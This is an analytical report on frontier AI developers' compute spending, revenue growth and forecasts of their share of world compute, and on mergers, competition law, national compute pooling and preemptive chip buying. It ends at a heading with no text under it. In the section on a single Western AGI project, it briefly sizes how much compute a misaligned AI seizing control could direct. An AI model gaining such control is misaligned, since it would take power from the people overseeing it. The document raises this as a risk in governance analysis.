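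Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. That makes $f$ about 40 per cent, measured by spending. By Downing's account, it was less than a third in the first half of 2026. So Anthropic increased the share of its compute used for research during the months when its revenue was growing fastest.

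OpenAI had gone the other way in 2025, when inference rose to about half of its compute. Smaller developers devote almost everything to research. Epoch AI's figures for two Chinese companies, which had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026, show how far a young developer is from a loop that pays for itself:

| Developer and period | Research compute | Customer compute | Customers' part | Revenue per dollar of compute |
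|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | $0.14 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | $0.29 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | $0.66 |

Serving few customers was not the only reason these companies earned little. Even if MiniMax had stopped all research and kept its revenue, that revenue would have been only 1.4 times its compute bill.

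Choosing $f$ means trading income now against income later. Suppose one developer uses half its compute to serve customers and keeps earning $50 million a year per serving megawatt. Another uses a third, and after a year its research has doubled its income per serving megawatt. In the first year, the second developer earns $17 million per megawatt of its whole fleet, a third less than the first developer's $25 million. In the second year it earns $33 million, a third more. This strategy works only if the research raises income enough and investors cover the first year's shortfall, as they have for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

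Some AI workers bring in no revenue because the developer uses them itself. Epoch AI estimates that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last a year, since use would grow about 4,000-fold, but for now these agents take up chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. In its prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz interprets the filing as a plan to have AI do the research that improves AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

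This second loop needs no customers, because the developer reinvests compute directly and gets a better model. The developer still needs income from the first loop, or money from investors, to rent the compute.

### Why revenue grew faster than compute

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 4.8 times as high. Its revenue per dollar of that spending therefore rose roughly 2.5-fold, from about $0.68 to $1.73.

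At the first-half rate, Anthropic's revenue in 2026 was 7.2 times its 2025 level, while its spending on research compute was at least 2.9 times as high and its spending on compute for customers at most 2.2 times. Revenue grew faster than compute spending because each dollar of compute spent on customers brought in at least $5.50 in the first half of 2026, up from $1.67 in 2025. Economies of scale were not the main reason. A developer can train a model once and sell it to any number of customers, whereas a firm that hires people has to train each of them, but if this had driven the gain, research would have taken a shrinking share of compute spending, and its share grew.

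The margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* would fit this if it means the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Serving them would then have cost about $2.4 billion in the half-year, or 27 per cent of the compute bill.

Better models are probably the largest cause. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold late in 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An agent that finishes a task earns more than one that needs constant correction, even if both use the same chips for the same time. Chips have also improved, so a dollar of new hardware now produces more answers. Software that serves more customers from each chip would have the same effect.

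None of these gains can continue at that pace for long. If revenue grew tenfold in a year and compute fourfold, revenue per dollar of compute would have to grow another 2.5-fold. Starting from the first half of 2026, with a third of compute serving customers, the margin on serving would have to reach about 93 per cent. Anthropic could instead triple $f$, but only once, and that would leave no compute for research. Otherwise $v$ and $p$ would have to rise together, so that compute spending also grew tenfold, and chip owners would then collect much of the income.

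The ratio has already turned down once, in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic rented so much compute at short notice.

### How far the income could grow

Standard growth theory suggests that loops like this will fade. Adding machines to a fixed number of workers raises output by less each time, because each worker can use only so many. Economists who expect AI to speed up growth use the same theory but drop the assumption that the number of workers is fixed. If a chip can do a person's job, twice as many chips do twice as much work, and an economy that puts a constant share of its output into chips keeps growing at a constant rate. If those chips also do research that makes each chip more productive, growth speeds up.

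A developer's reinvestment loop would be an early, small case of this. You and Bye think revenue is the best indicator to watch. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. These two were growing faster in 2026 than in 2025, from a much larger base.

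If their revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present size of the world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation, which they don't offer as a forecast, to show that within six years either the growth slows down or AI has reshaped the whole economy.

Compute would hit the same limit sooner, because once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require more than doubling the world's capital expenditure on AI every year, even with chips getting cheaper. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more compute each year, spending has to grow about threefold a year. It would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world's current output. Customers could pay for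 that only if AI had already made them much richer.

### The case for saturation

Competition can slow the loop well before the economy runs out of money. Nolan reports from Anthropic's third-quarter accounts that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. That is only 3.5 per cent of the quarter's revenue, but the loop is sensitive to price. If rivals had forced Anthropic to halve its prices in the first half of 2026 and it had sold the same amount of work, its revenue would have been about 0.9 times its compute bill instead of 1.8.

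A price cut can pay for itself only if the developer has spare chips, because a developer whose chips are all busy just sells the same work for less. OpenAI seems to have had some spare chips, since Dina lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for its recovery. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives more weight to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products.

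Anthropic also lost its lead in growth to OpenAI within a single quarter. Its quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent, while OpenAI's rose from 18 to almost 50. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter partly to customers' complaints about several of its models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. A reinvestment loop that was pulling Anthropic away from its rivals should have been hard to interrupt.

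Demand could also mature. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last likely buyers adopt them. You and Bye describe the ordinary path as growth that slows from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 per cent, and then to the 20 or 30 per cent of today's large technology companies. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after ChatGPT's release, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have produced a second such curve, in which case growth depends on whether another follows, for example from AI that can take over most office work.

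Customer evidence can support either view. Companies that were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, according to a retention figure Rijo quotes from the prospectus. About 250 customers have each spent more than $10 million over the past year. Existing customers therefore account for most of the growth, which is a good sign if they keep finding new work for the models. If they are mostly giving the same coding tools to more of their programmers, the growth will end when every programmer has them.

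Maturity wouldn't stop the income at once. You and Bye expect that if the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion a year and progress then froze in August 2027, AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry as more people adopted existing models. But a developer that had signed contracts that assumed continued growth would be in trouble long before its income stopped. In the minimal model, capacity shrinks in step with income. Anthropic's capacity can't, because, as Kahn points out, the company has signed contracts for years ahead and many of its customers haven't. In its prospectus, Anthropic says of its revenue that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

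Investors seem willing to accept heavy spending on AI resources, even if revenue lags behind. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, values Anthropic at $1.42 trillion. MarketWatch reports that he would cut his valuation only to $1.27 trillion if the company's spending on AI resources passed $600 billion before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up.

Physical work limits the developer's income in a different way. A product that costs $100 to make might include $30 for design, paperwork and other computer work, and $70 for materials, factory work and transport. If AI did all the computer work for $3, the product would cost $73. A developer with no rivals could charge at most $30 for replacing the computer work, however good its models became. Better models might also design a cheaper factory, but people would still have to build it.

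As the automated part of the work gets cheaper, customers spend a growing share of their budgets on whatever AI can't yet do. Software is close to an ideal market for this reinvestment loop because little of the work is physical, and it is also where AI developers have grown fastest. Income from a new drug or power station depends much more on laboratories, trials and construction crews. Robots would widen the market again, but a developer can't copy them like a model, because each one has to be manufactured.

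## Forecasts of the leading developers' share, checked against 2026

Several forecasters have estimated how much of the world's AI compute the leading developers will use. Their forecasts are closer than they look because they measure different things. One gives each developer's share of the stock, one gives the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic, and one mainly gives those two companies' share of the compute added each year.

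### AI 2027's forecast of April 2025

Romeo Dean's compute forecast in AI 2027 projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean estimated this total from assumptions about chip factories, packaging and memory, then divided it among users. He based the starting shares on evidence such as OpenAI's reported costs, which he converted into about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. The shares for 2027 are mostly his judgement. He expected developers with tens of billions of dollars in revenue to crowd out smaller buyers, and Google and Meta to move 80 to 90 per cent of their AI compute to their most advanced models.

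| User | Forecast's starting share, end of 2024 | Forecast for the end of 2027 | Estimate for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's frontier AI work | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| All five | 21% | 65% | 38% |

These are shares of the stock. The last column divides Epoch AI's estimates by 16 million running H100e. In the forecast's summary, the largest two or three developers have 15 to 20 per cent each, but in the detailed figures only OpenAI and Google are in that range.

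Dean made OpenAI the leader only for illustration. He modelled a single leader because he expected a lead to compound through revenue and automated research. In a footnote, he calls this highly uncertain and says the "leading AI company" could mean the top one to three companies.

### How the 2025 and 2026 rows turned out

The table compares the forecast with estimates based on Epoch AI's data and company accounts. OpenAI's average compute assumes smooth growth through each year.

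| | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Forecast for 2026 | Outcome or current trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock at year end | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running | 40 million | Just under 50 million sold, about 39 million running |
| Made during the year | 11 million | About 13 million | 25 million | About 29 million |
| Leader's average compute | 1 million | 0.9 million (OpenAI) | 4 million | 2.8–3.7 million (OpenAI) |
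| Leader's compute bill | $12.5–16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) | $30–40 billion | $50 billion expected (OpenAI) |
| Leader's revenue | $14 billion | $13.1 billion (OpenAI) | $45 billion | In nine months, $22.4 billion (OpenAI) and $33.2 billion (Anthropic) |

The forecast of the world total is close, partly because two errors cancelled. AI 2027 put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and forecast that it would roughly double in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that it started at about 6.7 million and tripled. Growth has since slowed towards the forecast rate. If the running stock grows 2.5-fold in 2027, it will reach about 98 million, almost exactly Dean's figure.

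Dean was further off on price. In his forecast, the leading developer pays $30 billion to $40 billion for an average of 4 million H100e in 2026, or $0.86 to $1.14 an hour for each. OpenAI is probably paying more than $1.50. Dean expected compute to get cheaper quickly, but rents rose. He also underestimated world spending, which he expected to reach $1 trillion in 2027 and which is approaching that in 2026. His forecast of the leader's share was still about right because developers raised more money than he expected.

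Dean's forecasts for some individual companies were quite wrong. He expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but it ended the year with about 0.6 million in total and then began renting chips to its rivals. He expected Google to add 2.2 million and its share of ownership to shrink, but it added 3.6 million and owned a quarter of all chips sold. Anthropic is about a year ahead of his forecast, since it should have 10 to 13 per cent of the running stock at the end of 2026 and he forecast 11 per cent for the end of 2027. It also had less compute at the end of 2024 than Dean thought, about 209,000 H100e according to Epoch AI rather than 360,000.

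Dean also expected a leading developer to start building its own data centres in late 2026, once its revenue approached $50 billion a year, and to own 6 per cent of the world's compute by the end of 2027. Anthropic passed that revenue by July 2026, but it still rents nearly all its compute.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, judged compute growth "mostly on pace" in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), with the possible exception of the largest single training run. Across all the quantitative predictions, they found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, and raised this to about 75 per cent in July. The compute forecasts have therefore held up better than the scenario as a whole. They were also easier to get right, because Dean's estimates of production and distribution depend little on how capable the models become.

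### Epoch AI's illustration of May 2026

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. It then gave what it called a naive illustration, in which the pair starts with 20 per cent and quadruples its compute every year, as OpenAI had been doing, while the world's stock triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80 per cent within five.

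How many of the new chips would that take? If a developer with a share $s$ of the stock multiplies its compute by $G$ in a year and the world multiplies its own by $g$, the developer adds $s(G-1)$ while the world adds $g-1$. Its share of additions is therefore

$$a = s\,\frac{G-1}{g-1}.$$

With $G = 4$ and $g = 3$, the pair has to take one and a half times its existing share.

| Year | Pair's share of stock at the start | Share of additions needed | Share of stock at the end |
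|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 84% |
| 6 | 84% | 126% | impossible |

In the sixth year the two companies would need more chips than the world makes, which is why Epoch AI says their growth must eventually slow to the pace of chip production. Until then, they can grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the chips each year.

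The slowdown would probably come earlier than the table suggests. If Google and Meta kept the chips they want for themselves, outsiders could get at most 60 to 75 per cent of new compute, and the two leading developers would reach that limit in about the fourth year. Other developers are growing too. The five largest had a combined 38 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and if all five grew a third faster than the world, their share would reach 100 per cent in a little over three years.

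Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, because even flat spending would add to the stock of compute for years and chips would keep improving. It also warns that the trend is based on very little data, and that much of the compute the pair would need is committed to other companies under long contracts.

The first year of the table fits 2026 fairly well. Year-end estimates imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will have added 5.4 to 8.8 million H100e during the year, or 23 to 38 per cent of the roughly 23 million that start running worldwide.

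### Dylan Patel's forecast of August 2026

Dylan Patel expects the same two companies' share to grow faster. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30 per cent of the compute added in 2026 and, based on contracts already signed, would take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. If the trend continues, he expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, which would mean taking 70 to 80 per cent of that year's additions.

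He gave the 2026 figure in August, so it is closer to an estimate than a forecast, and it may be slightly high. He expects both companies to end the year above 5 gigawatts and the world to add 30. If they reach 5 to 6 gigawatts each, together they will have added 6.7 to 8.7 gigawatts, or 22 to 29 per cent of the world's additions. He counts the chips Amazon uses to serve Claude as Anthropic's, but this makes little difference, since Epoch AI estimates that all such cloud-hosted use was roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

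OpenAI's own plan for 2027 was more modest. Epoch AI reported in May that OpenAI expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year. If that meant 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, OpenAI would add about 6.5 in 2027, or 13 per cent of the 50 that Dylan Patel expects to be added worldwide. An equal split of his forecast would require OpenAI to add 20 to 25 per cent. OpenAI has raised its spending plans since, so the gap may now be smaller.

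The pair had 18 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, and his additions would give it a majority by the end of 2028. Suppose the running stock grows 2.4-fold in 2026, 2.4-fold again in 2027 and 2.1-fold in 2028, which roughly follows from his gigawatts if each year's chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. The pair would then have about 25 per cent at the end of 2026 and 34 to 40 per cent at the end of 2027. Taking 70 to 80 per cent of additions in 2028 would bring it to between 54 and 60 per cent, but taking only half would leave it with 44 per cent. The majority therefore depends on 2028, the year for which the companies have the fewest contracts.

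The word "usable" makes his claim easier to meet, because newer chips are better at inference than their peak speed suggests. If the world's agentic inference capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li measured, older chips would make up so little of the total that the pair could reach a majority with just over half of the capacity added in 2028. But three years of growth at that rate is a lot to assume.

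### What the forecast depends on

Dylan Patel's first two conditions are that the companies can pay for such a large share, which he thinks would cost $25 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, and that Google, Meta and Amazon are willing to sell. Anthropic earns about $20 million a year per megawatt of its fleet, so its income couldn't yet cover even the lower price across the whole fleet.

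The developers must also be able to sell their best models, since that income supports their bids. He complained that safety rules were slowing OpenAI and Anthropic more than the Chinese developers of open-weight models, and cited a two-week pause in training at OpenAI.

Money and local politics could hold back construction. SemiAnalysis, his firm, models about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, at least $5 trillion of which would have to be borrowed. He expects that much borrowing to raise interest rates for everyone, and cites restrictions on data centres in New York and Texas.

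These obstacles affect the two companies' share differently. A ban on releasing a model directly reduces their income. A shortage of sites or credit mostly lowers the world total, and might even raise the share of companies that already have contracts for the capacity that gets built.

China could account for a larger share of new capacity after 2028. Dylan Patel estimates that its share is now below 10 per cent, but thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips. Little of that capacity would be available to OpenAI or Anthropic, so a majority reached at the end of 2028 could be hard to keep.

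### What the forecasts imply for one developer

The last column splits joint figures equally.

| Forecast | Made in | What it measures | Forecast share | Share for one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Stock, by developer, end of 2027 | OpenAI 20%, Google DeepMind 16%, Anthropic 11% | 20% for the leader |
| Epoch AI's illustration | May 2026 | Stock, OpenAI and Anthropic together | 20%, rising to about 80% within five years | 40% |
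| Dylan Patel | August 2026 | Additions in 2026, both together | About 30% | 15% |
| Same | August 2026 | Additions in 2027, both together | 40–50% | 20–25% |
| Same | August 2026 | Additions in 2028, both together | 70–80% | 35–40% |
| Same | August 2026 | Stock at the end of 2028, both together | "Most"; 54–60% on the calculation above | 27–30% |

The forecasts nearly agree about the end of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic together have 31 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute in AI 2027, 36 per cent after two years of Epoch AI's illustration, and 34 to 40 per cent on Dylan Patel's figures for added compute. The largest developer has about a fifth in each case. The forecasts also agree on the flow of new chips. In Dean's forecast, the leading developer grows from about 5 million H100e to 20 million during 2027, gaining a quarter of the 60 million made that year. The forecasts disagree about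 2028 and after, when OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share rises by about 20 percentage points in a year on Patel's figures and by 11 on Epoch AI's.

An equal split between OpenAI and Anthropic is a reasonable guess for 2026 and 2027 but less so later. According to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's spending is growing only threefold a year. At those rates Anthropic's spending, now nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's, would overtake it in late 2027 and be about 1.4 times as large by the end of 2028. If compute followed spending, a joint share of 57 per cent would then be about 34 per cent for Anthropic and 23 per cent for OpenAI. None of these forecasts gives one developer half of the world's compute before 2029. For that to happen, one of the two companies would also have to outbid the other.

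### Updates since August

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, revised its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Dean, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The headline forecasts concern dates rather than compute shares, but if they are right, the leading developer would reach that point with roughly a fifth of the world's compute, before the larger shares forecast for 2028.

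The scenario *Europe 2031* forecasts the world's total AI compute, building on AI 2027's forecast. Drawing on unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, it projects that limits on chip production will slow growth in AI data-centre power from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, when the world would have about 370 gigawatts. AI 2027's forecast had implied 435 gigawatts by 2030.

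If the stock of AI compute grew 1.25-fold a year, new chips would make up only a fifth of the year-end stock, so developers' shares would change slowly. A developer that held 30 per cent of the stock and bought 60 per cent of all new chips would have 36 per cent after a year, compared with 50 per cent if the stock were still tripling annually.

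## Mergers, government pooling and buying to exclude rivals

In the forecasts above, no developer buys enough chips to control half of the world's AI compute before 2029. A merger or government order would be quicker, because it would combine chips that companies already hold instead of waiting for new ones to be made. A developer could also raise its share by buying chips to keep them from rivals, even if it had little use for them itself.

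### What a merger would add

The table shows what some combinations would have held at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million H100e running worldwide.

| Combination | H100e | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 18% |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 3.3 million | 21% |
| DeepMind, with all of Google's chips | 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepMind, with all of Google's chips and Anthropic's | 4.1–4.6 million | 25–29% |
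| All five frontier developers | 6.1 million | 38% |

The fourth row is a range because Google may already have owned some of the chips Anthropic used. About 670,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e were at two Amazon sites, so at least those would have been new to Google, though Google would have rented them from Amazon.

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together should have 21 to 30 per cent of the world's running AI compute. Google probably owns a little over a quarter of all AI chips sold, so it could match them by giving DeepMind all its chips, but that would sacrifice its cloud and advertising businesses.

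A merger would also end some duplication. OpenAI and Anthropic each use half or more of their compute for research and training, and much of that work must overlap. A merged company could put their combined research compute toward developing one model.

A merged company would probably buy fewer new chips than the two companies do separately. In the earlier bidding example, two equal developers together took 69 per cent of new capacity at $33 million a megawatt, while one developer without an equal rival took 55 per cent at $22 million. A merged company seeking profit would therefore pay a third less per megawatt and leave more chips for everyone else. It would keep buying at the old rate only if it valued its share for reasons other than profit.

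Exclusive partnerships can limit a developer too. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. It owned about 17 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of that year, but needed most of them for other customers. OpenAI grew as fast as it did in 2025 partly because it also rented chips from Oracle and CoreWeave.

### How SpaceX became a landlord

The one large merger so far has spread chips out. Before it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. In May, SpaceX dissolved xAI into its own business and, in the same week, leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

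Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal, but Anthropic badly needed the chips. Its chief executive said it had planned for tenfold growth and was growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the deal gave SpaceX a famous cloud customer to show investors just before it sold shares to the public.

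*SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google became a tenant next, and that Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, then agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029. At Google's price, that would rent around 18,000 chips. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, though this includes revenue from its Grok models and from Cursor, a coding tool it had bought.

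SpaceX's developers used about 4 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. SpaceX's two sites held 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Its leases to Anthropic and Google leave it at most 840,000 of these, which would be about 2 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2026. The actual share depends on how fast Colossus 2 has grown since mid-2026 and how much of it Anthropic rents. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes Anthropic's agreements as covering both sites, while SpaceX trains its own Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

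### Merger review and competition law

In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying another's shares or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. Companies must notify the government of large purchases before completing them, but goods bought in the ordinary course of business are exempt. A developer can therefore order a million new chips from Nvidia without notifying the government, but it would need clearance to buy a rival with 100,000.

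Whether regulators would allow a merger of developers depends heavily on how they define the market. The US agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines presume harm if the merged company would have more than 30 per cent of a market and the merger makes that market noticeably more concentrated. They also presume harm if the merger adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, and takes it above 1,800. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18 per cent of all running AI compute at the end of 2025, below the 30 per cent line. Among the five frontier developers alone they had 48 per cent, and a merger would have raised the index from about 2,200 to 3,300, enough for a presumption of harm under either test.

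In reviewing a merger, regulators would probably look at who sells AI models rather than who uses chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest sellers, so regulators would very likely challenge a merger between them.

Regulators have mostly let through deals that stop short of a merger. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and more than $10 billion in Anthropic, and that the developers had to spend a large part of that money on their investors' clouds. Some agreements gave the investor exclusive or preferential rights, and the partnerships left open a full acquisition later.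 The staff warned that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit other developers' access to compute.

They made no finding that anyone had broken the law. Ferguson dissented from part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), days before he became the agency's chairman. Both developers have since added suppliers, which makes it harder for any one partner to cut them off.

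European merger rules apply only when a company gains lasting control of another business. The European Commission examined Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained such control. That year Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection. Several EU countries asked the Commission to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court limited which cases countries could refer. A lease that either side can end at 90 days' notice is much further from lasting control than either of those deals.

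Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose processor designs most of the chip industry licenses, is the clearest case of regulators stopping a purchase that would have given one company power over its rivals' hardware. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later.

The EU is now trying a different law on the cloud companies, the Digital Markets Act. It lets the Commission designate a large platform as a gatekeeper, which must then follow rules on fair access and on letting customers move their data. In June 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses qualified, although neither met the usual thresholds for users and revenue (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It planned a final decision for November (Stan, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers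 in November*, 2026). By 6 December it had not announced one, though Pritchard (*EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, 2026) cites a Reuters report that it would.

These rules would make it easier for a cloud customer to leave, but they put no limit on how many chips Amazon or Microsoft can buy or keep for its own models. Laws against abuse of a dominant position apply even to companies that grow without mergers. However, European courts normally presume dominance only at a market share of about 50 per cent or more, and American courts seldom find a monopoly below that. A developer with 20 or 30 per cent of the world's compute is well below that share.

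### What a national project could gather

A government could concentrate compute much further than any merger could, because it can change the law. Ownership at the end of 2025 gives a rough idea of the compute it could pool.

| Pool | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| United States: what the five frontier developers used | 38% of running chips |
| United States: everything the five hyperscalers owned | 71% of chips sold |
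| United States: the same, plus CoreWeave and xAI | 78% of chips sold |
| China: official purchases | just over 5% of chips sold |
| China: the same, plus smuggled chips | 7–13% of chips sold |

American companies also own some of the remaining 17 per cent, so a complete American pool might exceed 80 per cent. But the chips in that pool run search engines, advertising and other companies' software, and some are in other countries, whose governments might object. The 38 per cent is a better estimate of what a project could take without shutting down much else, although taking even that much would end the developers' service to their customers.

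Money would not be the obstacle. At the $1.70 an hour that OpenAI seems to have paid per H100e in 2025, renting what the five developers used would have cost about $90 billion a year, and renting all the hyperscalers' chips about $210 billion. The price would be higher now. A government could also leave the chips where they are and require that its own work be run first, as American presidents have done with military orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

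Pooling compute would help China more, although it has less to pool. AI 2027 estimated that Chinese users had 14 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2024 and used only a fifth of that, or 3 per cent of the world total, to develop frontier AI. In that scenario, China then pools roughly 12 per cent of the world's compute in one national effort.

If China had pooled 10 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, its project would have had about as much as OpenAI. If the United States had pooled its developers' chips in response, it would have had nearly four times as much as China. A Chinese project would also lose most of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad if foreign governments told the owners to stop renting it to them.

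### The argument over a single Western project

Some proposals for governing AI would merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) find it very unclear whether a merger would be good overall, and tentatively guess that it would be bad.

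Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. With several projects, each developer has competitors who can expose its mistakes and customers who can go elsewhere. A single project would remove that check and would probably tie the most capable AI closely to one government. A misaligned AI, or a small group of people, that gained control of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 would have directed 11 per cent of the world's running compute. Control of a merged American project would have meant directing 38 per cent or more.

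Security is one of the better arguments for merging. A rival state that wants to steal a model needs to break into only one of several companies, while a single project gives it fewer places to attack. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, and a government could help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

The effect on racing is harder to judge. Western developers would no longer be racing each other, so they could take more time over safety. A much larger American lead over China might leave room to slow down, or it might persuade China's government to pool its own chips and speed up. Because China gains so much from pooling, the second possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets.

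Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merged project would be as fast as expected from its chip count, because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer independent ideas. That is a reason to merge for people who want AI development to slow down. Another argument for merging is that if any project might produce a dangerous system, fewer projects mean fewer chances of that happening. This argument is strongest if the danger comes mainly from accidents, and weaker if a mistake would do more damage because nobody else had enough compute to respond.

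Hadshar and Davidson would rather work on making either arrangement go well than on bringing about a merger. Forethought has since examined a project shared among governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a series it describes as work in progress. One note, *An international project to develop AGI*, comes with a draft treaty in plain English. Such a project would have a larger share of the world's AI compute than any national one, and if China joined, no large holding of chips would remain outside it.

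### Buying chips so that rivals can't

Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, explain why a leading company might buy something it doesn't need. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer bid for a patent that would let the newcomer enter the market. The newcomer will pay up to the profit it expects to make, $\pi_R$. The monopolist will pay up to the profit it would lose, which is its profit alone, $\pi_M$, minus its profit alongside the newcomer, $\pi_L$. The monopolist therefore wins whenever

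$$\pi_M > \pi_L + \pi_R.$$

A monopolist will usually pay more for a patent than a potential competitor would, because two competitors undercut each other and make less between them than one monopolist. The monopolist may then leave the patent unused.

Suppose a leading developer makes $100 billion a year while it has no close rival, but $60 billion if a rival gets a cluster large enough to train a competing model. The rival would make $25 billion a year. The leader would pay up to $40 billion a year to keep the cluster from the rival, even if it left the cluster idle. The rival would pay at most $25 billion, so the leader would outbid it.

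Unlike a patent, a cluster has substitutes. If two clusters are for sale and either would serve a rival, the leader has to buy both, at $25 billion each, to protect $40 billion. It loses $10 billion if it leaves them idle. If it runs them and earns $15 billion from each, the net cost falls to $20 billion and exclusion is profitable again. A developer that wants to shut out rivals therefore has good reason to use the chips, which makes its motive hard to see from outside.

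*Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) shows how a company can profit by making its rivals' supplies more expensive, even without shutting them out completely. One of its examples is the aluminium maker Alcoa, which paid electricity companies to promise not to supply its competitors.

Chips could work the same way if the leader has long contracts and its rivals don't. Suppose the leader's bidding raises the yearly rent from $12.5 million to $20 million a megawatt. A rival that rents 2 gigawatts at the market price pays $15 billion more a year. The leader pays the increase only on its newest half-gigawatt, which adds $3.75 billion a year to its rent. If the rival then raises its prices or serves fewer customers, the leader may well earn back the extra rent.

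Google is better placed than Anthropic to buy up compute to exclude rivals, because it owns its chips. Anthropic rents so much of its compute at short notice that it would be one of the first companies shut out.

### When idle chips pay

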